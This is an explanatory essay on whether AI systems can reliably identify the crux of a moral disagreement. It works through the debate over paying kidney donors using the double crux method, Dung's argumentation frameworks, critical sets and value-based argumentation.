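# Can AI systems reliably find the crux of a value disagreement?

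## What is a crux, and what would finding one reliably mean?

A crux is a belief or value judgement that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. When two people disagree about a moral question, much of what they say to each other may not affect their conclusions, even if it turned out to be wrong. Finding the crux takes time, and researchers and developers now propose to give some of that work to AI systems. The system reads what each side has said, restates it as premises and a conclusion, and points to the premise on which the dispute depends.

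The dispute over paying living kidney donors is a good test case. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports that about 95,000 patients in the United States were waiting for a kidney, and that several thousand people died each year because they could not find a donor. At the time, paying a donor was illegal in every country except Iran. In the U.S. Congress, the *End Kidney Deaths Act* would offer a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to people who donate without naming a recipient. Noema's *How Much Is Your Kidney Worth?* reports that some in the medical community find such compensation morally repugnant.

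Suppose Ruth supports paying donors and Daniel opposes it. Ruth says that payment would save lives, and that donors should be free to decide what happens to their own bodies. Daniel says that the sellers would be people who need the money, and that this is exploitation.

### Turning a position into an argument

An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises that someone gives as reasons for it. Written out, Ruth's looks like this:

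1. Paying donors would produce more transplants and so save lives.
2. Competent adults have a right to do as they please with their own bodies, so long as they do not substantially harm others.
3. Therefore the law should allow payment.

And Daniel's:

1. Most sellers would be people who needed the money.
2. Buying a kidney from someone who needs the money exploits that person.
3. The law should forbid exploitative transactions, even when both parties agree to them.
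4. Therefore the law should not allow payment.

Each list is a reconstruction, which restates someone's position as explicit premises leading to a conclusion. Line 3 is an unstated premise. Daniel's argument needs it, but he left it out, as people usually do. Logicians call an argument with such a gap an enthymeme. The premise is also quite contestable. The philosopher Wertheimer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs*, thinks we should generally permit exploitation when both parties gain from it.

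A claim supports another claim by giving a reason to accept it, or attacks it by giving a reason to reject it. The same encyclopedia entry describes a proposal by the bioethicists Erin and Harris for a single public body that would buy all the kidneys at a reasonably generous price, accept sellers only from its own territory, and allocate the organs by medical need. That proposal attacks Daniel's line 2, since a fair price from a public buyer looks less like exploitation. Rippon, a critic of organ markets, counters that a high price would still leave some people selling out of economic desperation. An argument map is a diagram that shows claims like these in boxes, with links that mark support or attack.

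Writing a reconstruction already involves choices. Harris distinguishes exploitation as an unfair exchange, in which the seller gets too little, from exploitation as wrongful use of a person, which may involve no money. A higher price could answer Daniel's complaint if he means an unfair exchange, but not if he means wrongful use. His one-word complaint does not settle which premise belongs on the list.

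### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, built a method around cruxes. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook, Sabien describes a crux as an underlying belief that a conclusion rests on. For example, someone might favour school dress codes because they believe dress codes reduce distraction and soften class divisions. If clear evidence showed that dress codes do neither, that person might stop supporting them, or might keep supporting them and discover that their real reasons were different.

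A double crux is a single point that is a crux for both sides, who hold opposite views of it. Call the disputed conclusion A and the candidate point B. Ruth accepts both A and B, and would give up A if she gave up B. Daniel rejects both, and would accept A if he came to accept B. The two of them still disagree about B, but they now share a pair of conditionals: if B, then A; if not B, then not A. Sabien counts agreement on those if-then statements as success, whether or not anyone goes on to settle B. (Sabien's own wording is a little softer than the definition here. B need only have the potential to change either person's mind about A.)

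The method has five steps. First, the participants find a disagreement, which may be a difference in confidence rather than a contradiction. They then make it concrete by defining terms, choosing specific cases, and talking about actions where they can. Ruth and Daniel, for example, would replace "is it wrong to sell organs?" with "should Congress pass the tax credit?" Next they look for double cruxes, either by listing their own cruxes separately and comparing the lists, or by telling each other what it would take to change their minds. In the fourth step, which Sabien calls resonating, they imagine holding each side's view of the point they have found and check whether they hesitate over the if-then statement. Finally, they repeat the process, because the first promising B often rests on a C closer to the root of the dispute.

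The main step in finding a crux is to ask someone whether they would still hold their view if a particular claim were false. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* shows a facilitator doing this in a deliberately silly dispute. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, because tea causes cancer. The facilitator repeats the claim back until she agrees that it is what she means, then asks whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer. She would, so the claim is a crux for her. The facilitator then asks Alex, who likes tea, whether he believes it causes cancer. He doesn't, but he would change his mind about tea if it did, so the pair have a double crux.

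The crux is harder to find in Ruth and Daniel's disagreement. Daniel says he could accept payment if most sellers would not be people in need of money, so line 1 of his argument is a crux for him. But Ruth already accepts line 1. She thinks that an adult who is short of money can still make up her own mind. Since they don't disagree about line 1, the facilitator has to keep looking. A better candidate is the claim that consent given under financial pressure is good enough to make the sale acceptable, which Ruth accepts and Daniel rejects. If each says that changing their view of this claim would change their view of payment, it is a double crux, and no study of who sells kidneys would resolve their disagreement about it.

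The counterfactual question has weaknesses. A participant in one of Tyre's training sessions reported that a disagreement about whether advertising is bad on balance had a double crux in how bad its bad parts are. Both people would have changed their minds over it, but it only restated the dispute. "Payment would do more harm than good" would have the same defect in the kidney case. Another reader pointed out that a belief can pass the test without being anyone's original reason. Daniel might have come to believe that sellers would be poor because he already disliked the idea of selling. The question is also hard to answer honestly in public because, as Tyre notes, admitting that a claim would change your mind can sound like endorsing the claim. Sabien calls the method preliminary, with some early success but no formal study behind it.

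### Facts and values

Sabien's ideal ending is a checkable fact or a feasible experiment. Moral disputes often do not end there, and the philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the standard account of why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* sets out his distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when a couple remember different dates for their anniversary. They disagree in attitude when their desires or preferences cannot all be satisfied, as when one wants dinner somewhere with music and the other wants quiet. In another of his examples, a boy and his mother agree about the dangers of football, but he wants to play and she doesn't want him to.

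Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. For example, a union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, and they also want different things. The moral issue would remain open if they agreed on every fact but still had different aims, and it would be settled if their attitudes converged, even if some of the facts were still in doubt.

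Philosophers dispute his further view that moral disagreement essentially consists of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a rival view, on which someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong and someone who denies it simply hold incompatible beliefs, as they might about the age of the Earth. Reconstructing moral arguments raises a related puzzle, because many textbooks define an argument as a sequence of propositions. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) points out that if moral judgements are not propositions, moral arguments are not arguments in that sense. Finding cruxes doesn't require settling either question. We can define a value disagreement as a dispute that would remain, at least in part, if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. Daniel can still consider what he would conclude without "exploitation is wrong", whether that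 sentence expresses a belief or an attitude.

The kidney dispute involves both kinds of disagreement. Whether payment would increase the supply or drive away people who now donate for nothing is a factual question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that it would drive away living donors, partly because there are few of them to lose. They accounted for 6,542 of 41,356 US donations in 2021. The danger of the operation is also a factual question, and Britain's transplant service puts the donor's risk of death at about one in 3,000. But a critic can grant that payment would work and be safe, and still oppose it. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, appeals to the moral importance of the goods on sale, an objection that does not depend on anyone being harmed or failing to consent.

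Elias and colleagues ran something close to a counterfactual test on this dispute with 2,666 US residents. They described one system for paying donors to each respondent and asked whether the respondent would prefer it to the current system under five assumptions about the number of transplants. These ranged from no gain (about 19,000 transplants a year) to enough to meet the whole annual need (about 38,000). The number of transplants was a crux for about 18 percent of respondents, who opposed payment if it brought no gain but supported it once the gain was large enough. Across all five assumptions, another 21 percent opposed payment and 46 percent supported it.

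The last group is surprising because saving lives is the most obvious argument for payment, yet nearly half the sample would have allowed payment even if it produced no additional transplants. As the authors note, these people may still care about transplants. But an AI system that read Ruth's statement and named "payment would save lives" as her crux could easily be wrong, even if she had given that argument prominently.

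The survey also found concern about fairness, a value that neither Ruth nor Daniel has mentioned. Support was about 15 percentage points lower when the patient would pay the donor than when a public agency would, mainly because respondents thought it unfair for kidneys to go to those who could pay. The analysis accounted for 5 percent of the variation in support without respondents' moral ratings of the systems, and 30 percent with them. This is only a correlation, and people may rate a policy as fair because they already like it, though here they gave the ratings before they voted.

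### Four tests for a reliably found crux

Ruth and Daniel can object immediately if a human facilitator guesses their crux wrong. An AI system may work from a written statement whose author isn't there to object, and may do this for thousands of people, so it helps to define success in advance. A reliably found crux should pass four tests.

- It is faithful: its holder recognises it. The system would fail if it reported Daniel's worry as "donors would get too little money" when he meant that buying organs uses people wrongfully.
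- It is decisive: changing it changes the conclusion. The system would fail if it named the number of transplants as Daniel's crux and he turned out to be one of those who say no at every level.
- It is stable: rewording the input does not change it. The system would fail if it found a dispute about consent when Ruth wrote "compensating donors", and a dispute about human dignity when she wrote "buying kidneys".
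- It is even-handed: errors do not favour a side. The system would fail if it tended to fill the gaps in Ruth's argument with sensible premises and the gaps in Daniel's with silly ones, such as "poor people cannot make decisions".

The first two tests correspond to Tyre's opening moves, which are to restate the point until the speaker agrees and then ask the counterfactual question. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Daniel might recognise a premise as his own and still be able to abandon it without changing his mind. Some people may have no decisive premise, if they hold a view on several grounds and any few of them would be enough to support it.

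Definitions of a crux vary most on whether it must be decisive. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two consultants who start with different answers look for a crux at each turn and may then revise their positions. In this protocol, a crux is any disputed premise, inference step or subquestion extracted from the mismatch between their arguments. A system can find such a crux by comparing two texts, whereas the stricter definition requires it to predict correctly whether resolving the point would change someone's mind.

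### Why use AI for this?

The main reason is that skilled people are scarce. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real conversation, and most of that time goes to handling defensiveness and translating between the participants' ways of thinking, rather than to finding cruxes. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) notes that expert human facilitators cost too much to use at scale. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduces a chatbot for double crux conversations and gives the same reason, that facilitators are hard to find outside rationality workshops.

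AI systems can also read far more than a person can. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that language models can summarise and cluster opinions across thousands of contributions, which would otherwise take teams of trained facilitators. Its case depends partly on the models supporting people's own reflection and exchange without having to make judgements on anyone's behalf. Naming a crux makes such judgements harder to avoid. A summary of Daniel's statement can stay close to his words, but to say that his opposition depends on his view of consent under financial pressure, the system has to supply premises he never stated and predict what he would conclude without them.

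## How does formal argumentation locate the point where two sides part?

If an AI system has filled the gaps in what Ruth and Daniel said and mapped their arguments, it can partly calculate which arguments decide the outcome. Formal argumentation theory, a branch of AI research that grew out of work on reasoning with incomplete and conflicting information, studies such calculations. It has exact definitions of which arguments a person can hold together, which ones settle all the rest, and which ones survive no matter what the person values most. None of these definitions quite matches that of a crux, and a small version of the kidney dispute can show where they differ.

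### Dung's framework

Most of the field builds on the theory in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Dung treats each argument as a point with no internal structure, leaving out its premises and wording.

Dung's theory is a formal version of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate because the other government doesn't recognise it. The second replies that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither speaker has won yet. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising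 it. That attacks the second speaker's reply, and nobody has attacked it in turn, so the first speaker wins the exchange as it stands.

The easiest way to compute such results is with a labelling, which marks every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Booth, Caminada and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Disagreement in Argument-based Reasoning*, use these rules:

- An argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected. An argument with no attackers is therefore accepted automatically.
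- An argument is rejected exactly when at least one of its attackers is accepted.
- Any other argument is undecided.

A labelling that obeys the rules at every argument is called complete. The quarrel has only one complete labelling. The terrorism argument is accepted because nothing attacks it. The second speaker's reply is rejected because the terrorism argument attacks it. The first speaker's original argument is accepted because its only attacker, that reply, is rejected.

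Dung himself worked with sets instead of labels. In his terms, a set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another member and the set strikes back at everything that attacks one of its members. If it also contains every argument that it defends in this way, it is a complete extension. The two approaches agree, since the accepted arguments in a complete labelling always form a complete extension, and each complete extension comes from exactly one complete labelling. (Other theories give arguments graded strengths in place of three labels.)

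Many frameworks have several complete labellings. If a framework contains only two arguments, and they attack each other, we can accept either one and reject the other, or leave both undecided. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe the undecided label as abstaining from an opinion. A cautious reasoner would abstain, and a bolder one would pick a side. The theory permits both, which makes it useful for studying disagreement, because two people can start from the same framework, follow the same rules, and still reach different labellings.

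### The kidney dispute as a framework

Ruth and Daniel's dispute needs only three arguments to begin with.

- A: The law should allow payment, because it would save lives.
- B: Payment exploits the poor.
- C: Adults may choose for themselves, even when they are short of money.

B attacks A, and B and C attack each other. The rules allow three complete labellings:

| Labelling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
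| Ruth's | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Daniel's | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Abstaining | undecided | undecided | undecided |

We can check Ruth's row against the rules. If we assume C is accepted, then B is rejected. B is the only attacker of A and of C, so both are accepted, which is consistent with our assumption.

Booth and colleagues use the critical set to formalise where two sides part. A set of arguments is critical if any two complete labellings that agree on that set agree on every argument. Once we know how someone labels the critical set, we can therefore work out the rest of their labels. A critical set is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from being critical.

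In the three-argument map, B alone is a critical set. Someone who accepts B must reject A and C, someone who rejects B must accept both, and someone who is undecided about B must be undecided about both. C alone is critical for the same reason. So far this fits what a facilitator would say, that the dispute depends on whether the poor can freely choose to sell.

But A alone is critical too, because if we know that someone accepts A, we can infer that they reject B and accept C. A is the conclusion of the whole dispute, so telling Ruth and Daniel that they disagree because one accepts A and the other doesn't would not help them. Critical sets allow us to infer the reasons from the conclusion as easily as the conclusion from the reasons, but a facilitator wants only inferences from reasons to conclusion.

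Booth and colleagues also group arguments into issues. Two arguments belong to the same issue if they get the same label in every complete labelling, or opposite labels in every one (with undecided counting as its own opposite). All three arguments here form a single issue, so by this count Ruth and Daniel have one disagreement, even though they differ on three labels.

### Adding a dispute about the facts

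Now add a factual dispute that was missing from the first map.

- D: Payment would drive out unpaid donors, so the supply of kidneys would not rise.
- E: Payment would increase the supply.

D attacks A, since A relies on payment saving lives, and D and E attack each other. The map now contains two separate quarrels, B against C and D against E, and A depends on both. Each quarrel can go three ways, so there are nine complete labellings. The label of A in each is as follows:

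| | D accepted | D rejected | D undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B accepted** | A rejected | A rejected | A rejected |
| **B rejected** | A rejected | A accepted | A undecided |
| **B undecided** | A rejected | A undecided | A undecided |

In the larger map, no single argument is critical any more. If someone accepts B, we know that they reject A and C, but we know nothing about D and E. There are now four minimal critical sets, each with one member from B and C and one from D and E. A belongs to none of them, because five of the nine labellings reject A, so if someone rejects it we learn little about why. The larger map in effect separates the conclusion from the reasons, but only because the conclusion now faces two independent lines of attack.

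The issues are {A}, {B, C} and {D, E}. Booth and colleagues prove that taking one argument from each issue always gives a critical set, but that set need not be minimal. Here {A, B, D} is critical, but A is redundant.

Issues were introduced because minimal critical sets are a poor way to measure how far apart two people are. Suppose three arguments attribute global warming mainly to volcanoes, the sun, and humans respectively, and each attacks the other two. Any two of them form a minimal critical set. Someone who blames volcanoes and someone who blames the sun differ on both arguments in the set {volcanoes, sun}, but on only one in {volcanoes, humans}, because both reject the human explanation. The measured distance therefore depends on which set we pick. A system that reported one minimal critical set as the crux of a dispute would be making the same arbitrary choice.

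### Critical for the map, but not for the person

The bigger problem is that a critical set is defined for the whole map rather than for a particular person, as a crux is. For example, three people might all reject A on the five-argument map.

- Daniel accepts B and E. He thinks payment would increase the supply of kidneys, but that it would exploit the sellers.
- Maya accepts C and D. She has no objection to adults selling, but she thinks the supply wouldn't rise.
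- Omar accepts B and D. He thinks payment would exploit people and wouldn't work either.

B is a crux for Daniel because he would accept A if he changed his mind about B. Changing her mind about B would only give Maya another reason to reject A. Her crux is D. Anyone who accepts D rejects A whatever they think of B, as the first column of the table shows. Yet B and D have the same standing for everyone in the theory of critical sets.

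No single argument is a crux for Omar. He would have to give up both B and D to change his mind about A, because either one is enough for him to reject it. Ruth accepts C and E, and losing either would make her reject A. She therefore has a double crux with Daniel in the conflict between B and C, and one with Maya in the conflict between D and E. She and Omar have no double crux, even though they agree on the map and could list every point on which they differ.

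In *Beyond But-for Test*, Liu, Shao and Liao (2026) come closer to the question a facilitator asks. They start from one labelling and ask whether a chosen argument would still be accepted if certain others were labelled differently. They turn the labelling rules into equations, one for each argument, which compute its label from the labels of its attackers. To test the effect of rejecting an argument B, they replace B's equation with the fixed label "rejected" and solve the rest again.

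They also allow some arguments, which they call witnesses, to be held at their actual labels. In the kidney map, if we fix B as rejected and leave everything else free, the conflict between D and E can be resolved in three ways, so A might be accepted, rejected or undecided. Omar accepts both B and D, so to test what rejecting B alone would change for him, we have to hold D at "accepted", and A then stays rejected. Their method can also change several arguments at once, which his case requires. If we fix both B and D as rejected, A becomes accepted.

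Earlier methods mostly used what lawyers call the but-for test, under which a single factor is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. Liu and colleagues object that the test misses some real causes. Omar's position is an example of one of their two problem cases, overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough. The other is preemption, where a backup would take over if the actual cause were removed. Suppose Ruth answers the charge of exploitation by pointing to a single public buyer that pays a fair price, but would fall back on the seller's right to choose if someone talked her out of that answer. The fair-price answer now protects her conclusion, but it fails the but-for test because the fallback would protect the conclusion without it. If we hold the fallback at "rejected", we can see that her conclusion depends on the fair price.

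Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues want to explain why an argument is accepted, and the fair price explains well why Ruth supports payment today. But for finding cruxes, the but-for test gives the right result here. Ruth would still support payment if the fair-price answer were refuted, so having her and Daniel study kidney prices would not help settle their disagreement.

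### How hard are these things to compute?

For a map of five arguments, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the three labels, and a program can test all of them against the rules almost instantly. Large maps are harder. In *Complexity Properties of Critical Sets of Arguments*, Booth, Caminada and colleagues work out how hard it is to check a proposed answer in the worst case.

Checking whether a set is critical is coNP-complete. Two complete labellings that agree on the set but disagree elsewhere are short evidence that it is not critical, and they can be verified quickly. Showing that a set is critical requires ruling out every such pair. No known method does this quickly for all maps, and one that did would prove that P equals NP. Checking whether a set is a minimal critical set is harder still in principle. It is Dp-complete, meaning that it combines a coNP question with one where a "yes"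 has short evidence. Here, the first question is whether the set is critical, and the second is whether it would stop being critical if any one member were removed. Checking whether a group of arguments is an issue is also Dp-complete.

A map can also have a huge number of correct answers. Booth and colleagues show that some maps with n arguments have at least 2^(n/3) minimal critical sets. In the kidney map, for example, each independent quarrel we attach to A triples the number of complete labellings and doubles the number of minimal critical sets. With twenty quarrels, the map would have only 41 arguments but about 3.5 billion labellings and over a million minimal critical sets. A map that regular is easy to analyse by eye, but a tangled one of the same size might not be.

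I don't expect this to be the main obstacle in a dispute between two people, who are unlikely to produce hundreds of interlocking arguments. Booth and colleagues point out that other standard questions about frameworks are as hard or harder in theory, but that in experiments, algorithms based on labellings often answer such questions in a reasonable time. The results matter more for a system that merges thousands of contributions into one map. It would probably have to rely on approximate answers, or on maps whose structure makes the computation easier.

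Critical sets also depend on which labellings we allow. If we forbid the undecided label, so that everyone must accept or reject each argument, both kidney maps keep the same critical sets. But Booth and colleagues give an example in which a single argument becomes critical only under a rule of this kind.

Another approach is to remove an argument and measure the effect. *On Diagnostic Arguments in Abstract Argumentation* (Robinson, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that does this for intelligence analysts. Analysts' standard method already includes asking whether a conclusion would hold without a given piece of evidence, but people find this hard because they have to act as though they had never seen the evidence. The algorithm first computes all the complete labellings. It then splits the arguments into two groups and measures, in bits, how much the labels of one group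 reveal about the labels of the other. It repeats this for every possible split, then removes one argument and measures again. The change is that argument's diagnosticity score.

In the three-argument kidney map, the scores separate the conclusion, A, from the arguments that decide it, B and C, which critical sets could not do. If we delete A, B and C still attack each other. If we delete B, nothing attacks A or C, so both are accepted. If we delete C, nothing attacks B, so A is rejected. Averaged over the possible splits, deleting B or C changes the measure by about 1.2 bits, while deleting A changes it by about 0.4 bits.

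The algorithm measures an argument's effect on the whole map rather than on a chosen conclusion, so the top-scoring argument isn't necessarily the crux for that conclusion. Robinson and colleagues tested it on one abstract example with five arguments. Three of them, r, s and t, all attack one another; r and s also attack q; and q attacks p. The algorithm ranked t first and q second. But someone who cared only about p would be most interested in q, because q is its only attacker and deleting it guarantees that p is accepted. They also acknowledge that the algorithm takes a lot of computation, and they leave a comparison with human analysts for future work.

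### When the two sides rank their values differently

The labelling rules treat B and C as equally good choices, so they don't explain why Ruth picks C and Daniel picks B. The overview *Value-based Argumentation* describes the same gap in general terms, saying that when a reasoner faces a dilemma, the standard theory either lets them believe neither side or lets them believe whichever they like, and gives no reason for choosing.

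*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) draws on the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that people often disagree about what to do without either of them having made a mistake in logic. In Bench-Capon's example, one person wants to raise taxes to promote equality, and another wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which is more important.

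A value-based framework extends Dung's with a list of values. Each argument promotes one value, and each person ranks the values. The formal literature calls this ranking an audience. An attack fails for a person who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Bench-Capon calls a successful attack a defeat. To find out which arguments a person accepts, we delete the attacks that fail for them and apply Dung's rules to what is left. Each strict ranking gives exactly one set of accepted arguments, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value.

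Without D and E, the earlier map has three arguments. In this example, A promotes life, B promotes the protection of vulnerable people, and C promotes autonomy. These three values can be ranked in six ways.

| Value ranking, highest first | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| life, protection, autonomy | A, B | C |
| life, autonomy, protection | A, C | B |
| autonomy, life, protection | A, C | B |
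| autonomy, protection, life | A, C | B |
| protection, life, autonomy | B | A, C |
| protection, autonomy, life | B | A, C |

A is accepted under four of the six rankings, and rejected only when protection comes first.

Two people can accept A for different reasons. A transplant surgeon with the ranking in the first row, for example, accepts B, so she thinks payment exploits the poor, and she rejects C. She still supports payment because she ranks life above protection, which makes B's attack on A fail. A libertarian with the ranking in the fourth row puts life last, so B's attack on A would succeed if C had not already defeated B. He and the surgeon could vote for the same bill even though they disagree about whether payment is exploitation, whether adults may choose, and how important it is to save lives.

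The surgeon and the libertarian also have different cruxes. In the table, a person accepts A if they rank either life or autonomy above protection. The surgeon meets only the first condition, so her crux is the comparison between life and protection. The libertarian meets only the second, so his is the comparison between autonomy and protection. Someone with the ranking in the second or third row meets both, and would still accept A after reversing either comparison. Opponents of A have to rank protection above both life and autonomy, so reversing either comparison would lead them to accept A.

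Suppose Daniel ranks protection first. The question he should discuss with a supporter then depends on the supporter. With the surgeon, the double crux is whether saving a life matters more than protecting a seller. With the libertarian, it is whether a person's choice matters more than that protection. Daniel has no double crux with someone who ranks protection last, because no single comparison would change that person's mind. Ruth may rank protection last if she cares as much about freedom and saving lives as her statement suggests.

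This framework gives the clearest formal picture of a value disagreement. All parties work with the same arguments, agree on which arguments attack which, and have no factual disputes. They differ only in how they rank values, and the framework can identify the pair of values whose order matters.

### Arguments that every ranking accepts

Bench-Capon was mainly interested in persuasion, and so in whether an argument could win people over regardless of how they ranked their values. He calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable under every ranking, subjectively acceptable if it is acceptable under only some, and indefensible if it is acceptable under none. An objectively acceptable argument isn't necessarily true, but anyone who agrees to the map has to accept it, whatever their ranking.

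None of the three kidney arguments is objectively acceptable, since each has its own value and each is attacked. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* that when every argument on a map has its own value, only an argument that nothing attacks can be objectively acceptable, because anyone can reject an attacked argument by putting its attacker's value first.

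When some arguments share a value, two people with opposite priorities may both have to accept the same argument, though for different reasons. Suppose three arguments form a cycle, so that X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. Under the plain rules, nothing can be accepted. If we accept X, we reject Y, so we accept Z, which attacks X. Now suppose there are only two values, and X promotes one while Y and Z promote the other. In an early version of the theory, Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* proves that X is then accepted under either ranking. If X's value ranks higher, Z's attack on X fails, so X stands. If the other value ranks higher, X's attack on Y fails, so Y stands. Y then defeats Z, X's only attacker, because an attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds.

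Kim and colleagues give an example of a dispute about a city development that involves three values (sustainability, economics and traffic), with two arguments about each. Each of the six arguments is accepted under at least one ranking of the values, and the two traffic arguments are accepted under every ranking, although one of them is under attack. Such a finding would help a mediator by identifying points on which people could agree without first agreeing about their priorities.

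The computation can be slow because k values have k! strict rankings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten values. Deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. Bench-Capon expects this to matter little in practice, because many disputes involve only two or three values.

### Hal, Carla and the facts

Bench-Capon's main example is a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses, he enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and takes some of her insulin while she is out. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

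The 2003 paper builds the map step by step. The first argument, which promotes life, is that Hal was justified because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life. An argument promoting property attacks it on the ground that infringing Carla's property rights is wrong. A second property argument attacks that one on the ground that Hal has not infringed Carla's rights if he compensates her. Whether life or property ranks higher, the result at this stage is that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

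The philosopher George Christie argued that Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. This argument promotes life and attacks the compensation argument, so whether Hal must pay now depends on how life and property are ranked. He is still justified in taking the insulin under either ranking. Under Dung's rules, which don't include values, Christie's argument would have defeated the compensation argument and so revived the property objection, which would then have defeated Hal's justification.

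If someone then objects that Hal put Carla's own life at risk, ranking life first no longer protects Hal, because this objection also promotes life. His justification, though based on saving a life, now holds only if property ranks above life, because only then does the promise of compensation defeat the objection.

Hal's justification becomes objectively acceptable again if Carla has plenty of insulin, because then he has not endangered her. Bench-Capon represents facts by treating "fact" as an extra value that everyone must rank first, on the ground that rejecting a known fact because of one's values is wishful thinking. The fact about Carla's supply therefore defeats the objection for everyone.

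If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, the map needs two factual arguments that attack each other, and ranking the values no longer gives a single answer. Bench-Capon holds that the person being persuaded may resolve the doubt however suits them. Someone who ranks life first can assume that Carla was short of insulin and keep rejecting Hal's justification. An argument can therefore persuade a determined opponent only if it holds up under every ranking of the values and every version of the facts that remains possible. If it doesn't, he suggests that the parties settle the facts first.

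We can put D and E back into the kidney dispute in the same way. D is a factual argument, so it defeats A under all six rankings. The ranking of life, protection and autonomy therefore makes no difference to A for someone who accepts D, while the table of six rankings applies as before for someone who accepts E. If a mediator began by asking Maya how she ranks her values, her ranking could not yet change her view of A.

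### Every result depends on the map

All of these calculations begin after someone has decided what the arguments are. Baroni and colleagues divide the process into three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks, working out which arguments to accept, and drawing conclusions from the accepted arguments. They warn that Dung's theory, which covers only the second step, is not sufficient alone. Bench-Capon likewise assumes that the disputants agree about which arguments to consider and which attack which, but Ruth and Daniel have not agreed on this.

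His own two treatments of Hal and Carla show how much the first step matters. In the 2003 map, which includes the fact about her insulin, Hal's justification is accepted under any ranking of values. The earlier paper maps the same story with six arguments, and the claim that Hal may take the insulin to save his life is rejected under any ranking. Deleting just the argument about the danger to Carla from that earlier map makes the claim acceptable to anyone who ranks life above property. The earlier paper also includes advice on where to add an argument to change the status of one you care about. Doing this is normal in a debate, but whoever draws the map for both sides can also do it, and may do so without meaning to.

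The value assigned to an argument can matter just as much. I labelled B as an argument about protection, but someone else might say it is about life, because the operation carries a risk of death that the poor would bear. A and B would then promote the same value, so B's attack on A could no longer fail, and a person who ranks life first would have to reject A, which they accepted under the original label.

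The kidney map also has no place for the many respondents in the survey by Elias and colleagues who supported payment even without additional transplants. On the five-argument map, anyone who believes there would be no additional transplants accepts D and must reject A, which is the only argument for payment, since C only defends A against B. To represent these respondents, we would need a sixth argument, F, that the law should allow payment because adults have a right to sell, whether or not payment saves lives. B would attack F, but D would not. Maya, who accepts C and D, rejects A on either map. Without F, she appears to oppose payment, and her crux is the supply of kidneys. With F on the map, she accepts it and supports payment. The labelling rules cannot determine which map represents her views.

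## Do people's moral positions have cruxes to find?

Ruth and Daniel have clear cruxes because each of their arguments has only two or three premises. Real people may hold a moral view for a dozen reasons, or may have reached it before finding any. In either case, a system that always names a crux will name something that isn't one. Even a correctly named crux may be a difference in values that nobody can argue about further, or a difference that the parties were better off not noticing.

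### Many modest reasons

In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argues that cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people disagree, and that double cruxes are much rarer. His example is belief in God. Lewis is a sceptic partly because evil exists, but he expects he would stay fairly sceptical even if someone persuaded him that the argument from evil fails. A believer who came to accept the argument might keep believing on other grounds.

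Daniel's view could be like this too. Suppose he has four reasons against paying kidney donors. Exploitation counts for 4, and the danger of the operation, the loss of unpaid donors and a dislike of treating organs as goods count for 2 each. On the other side, the lives saved count for 5. He opposes payment by 10 to 5. If he stopped worrying about exploitation, he would still oppose it by 6 to 5, so none of his reasons is a crux. (Omar, on the earlier map, had no single crux because either of his reasons was enough by itself. Here no reason is enough by itself.)

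A system could still usefully tell Daniel that he would change his mind if he gave up exploitation and any one of his other three reasons, or if he kept exploitation and gave up the other three. It could also tell him how much each reason matters. If we add the reasons one at a time in random order, exploitation is the one that tips him into opposition in half of the possible orders, and each of the others is in a sixth. (These shares are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide credit among the members of a team.) A conversation with Daniel should therefore start with exploitation, though it will probably need to cover other reasons too. The hard part is getting the weights. I made up Daniel's, and few people could state their own.

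Lewis recommends a looser version of the same idea, based on how he has seen good philosophers argue. Both sides offer the considerations that matter most to them. They choose which to discuss first based on how much each one affects their overall confidence and how likely anyone is to change their mind about it, and they move on when the next topic looks more promising. A genuine double crux can therefore be a poor topic. A utilitarian and a deontologist arguing about euthanasia often know that their moral theories are a double crux, but they discuss something else because neither expects to convert the other in one conversation.

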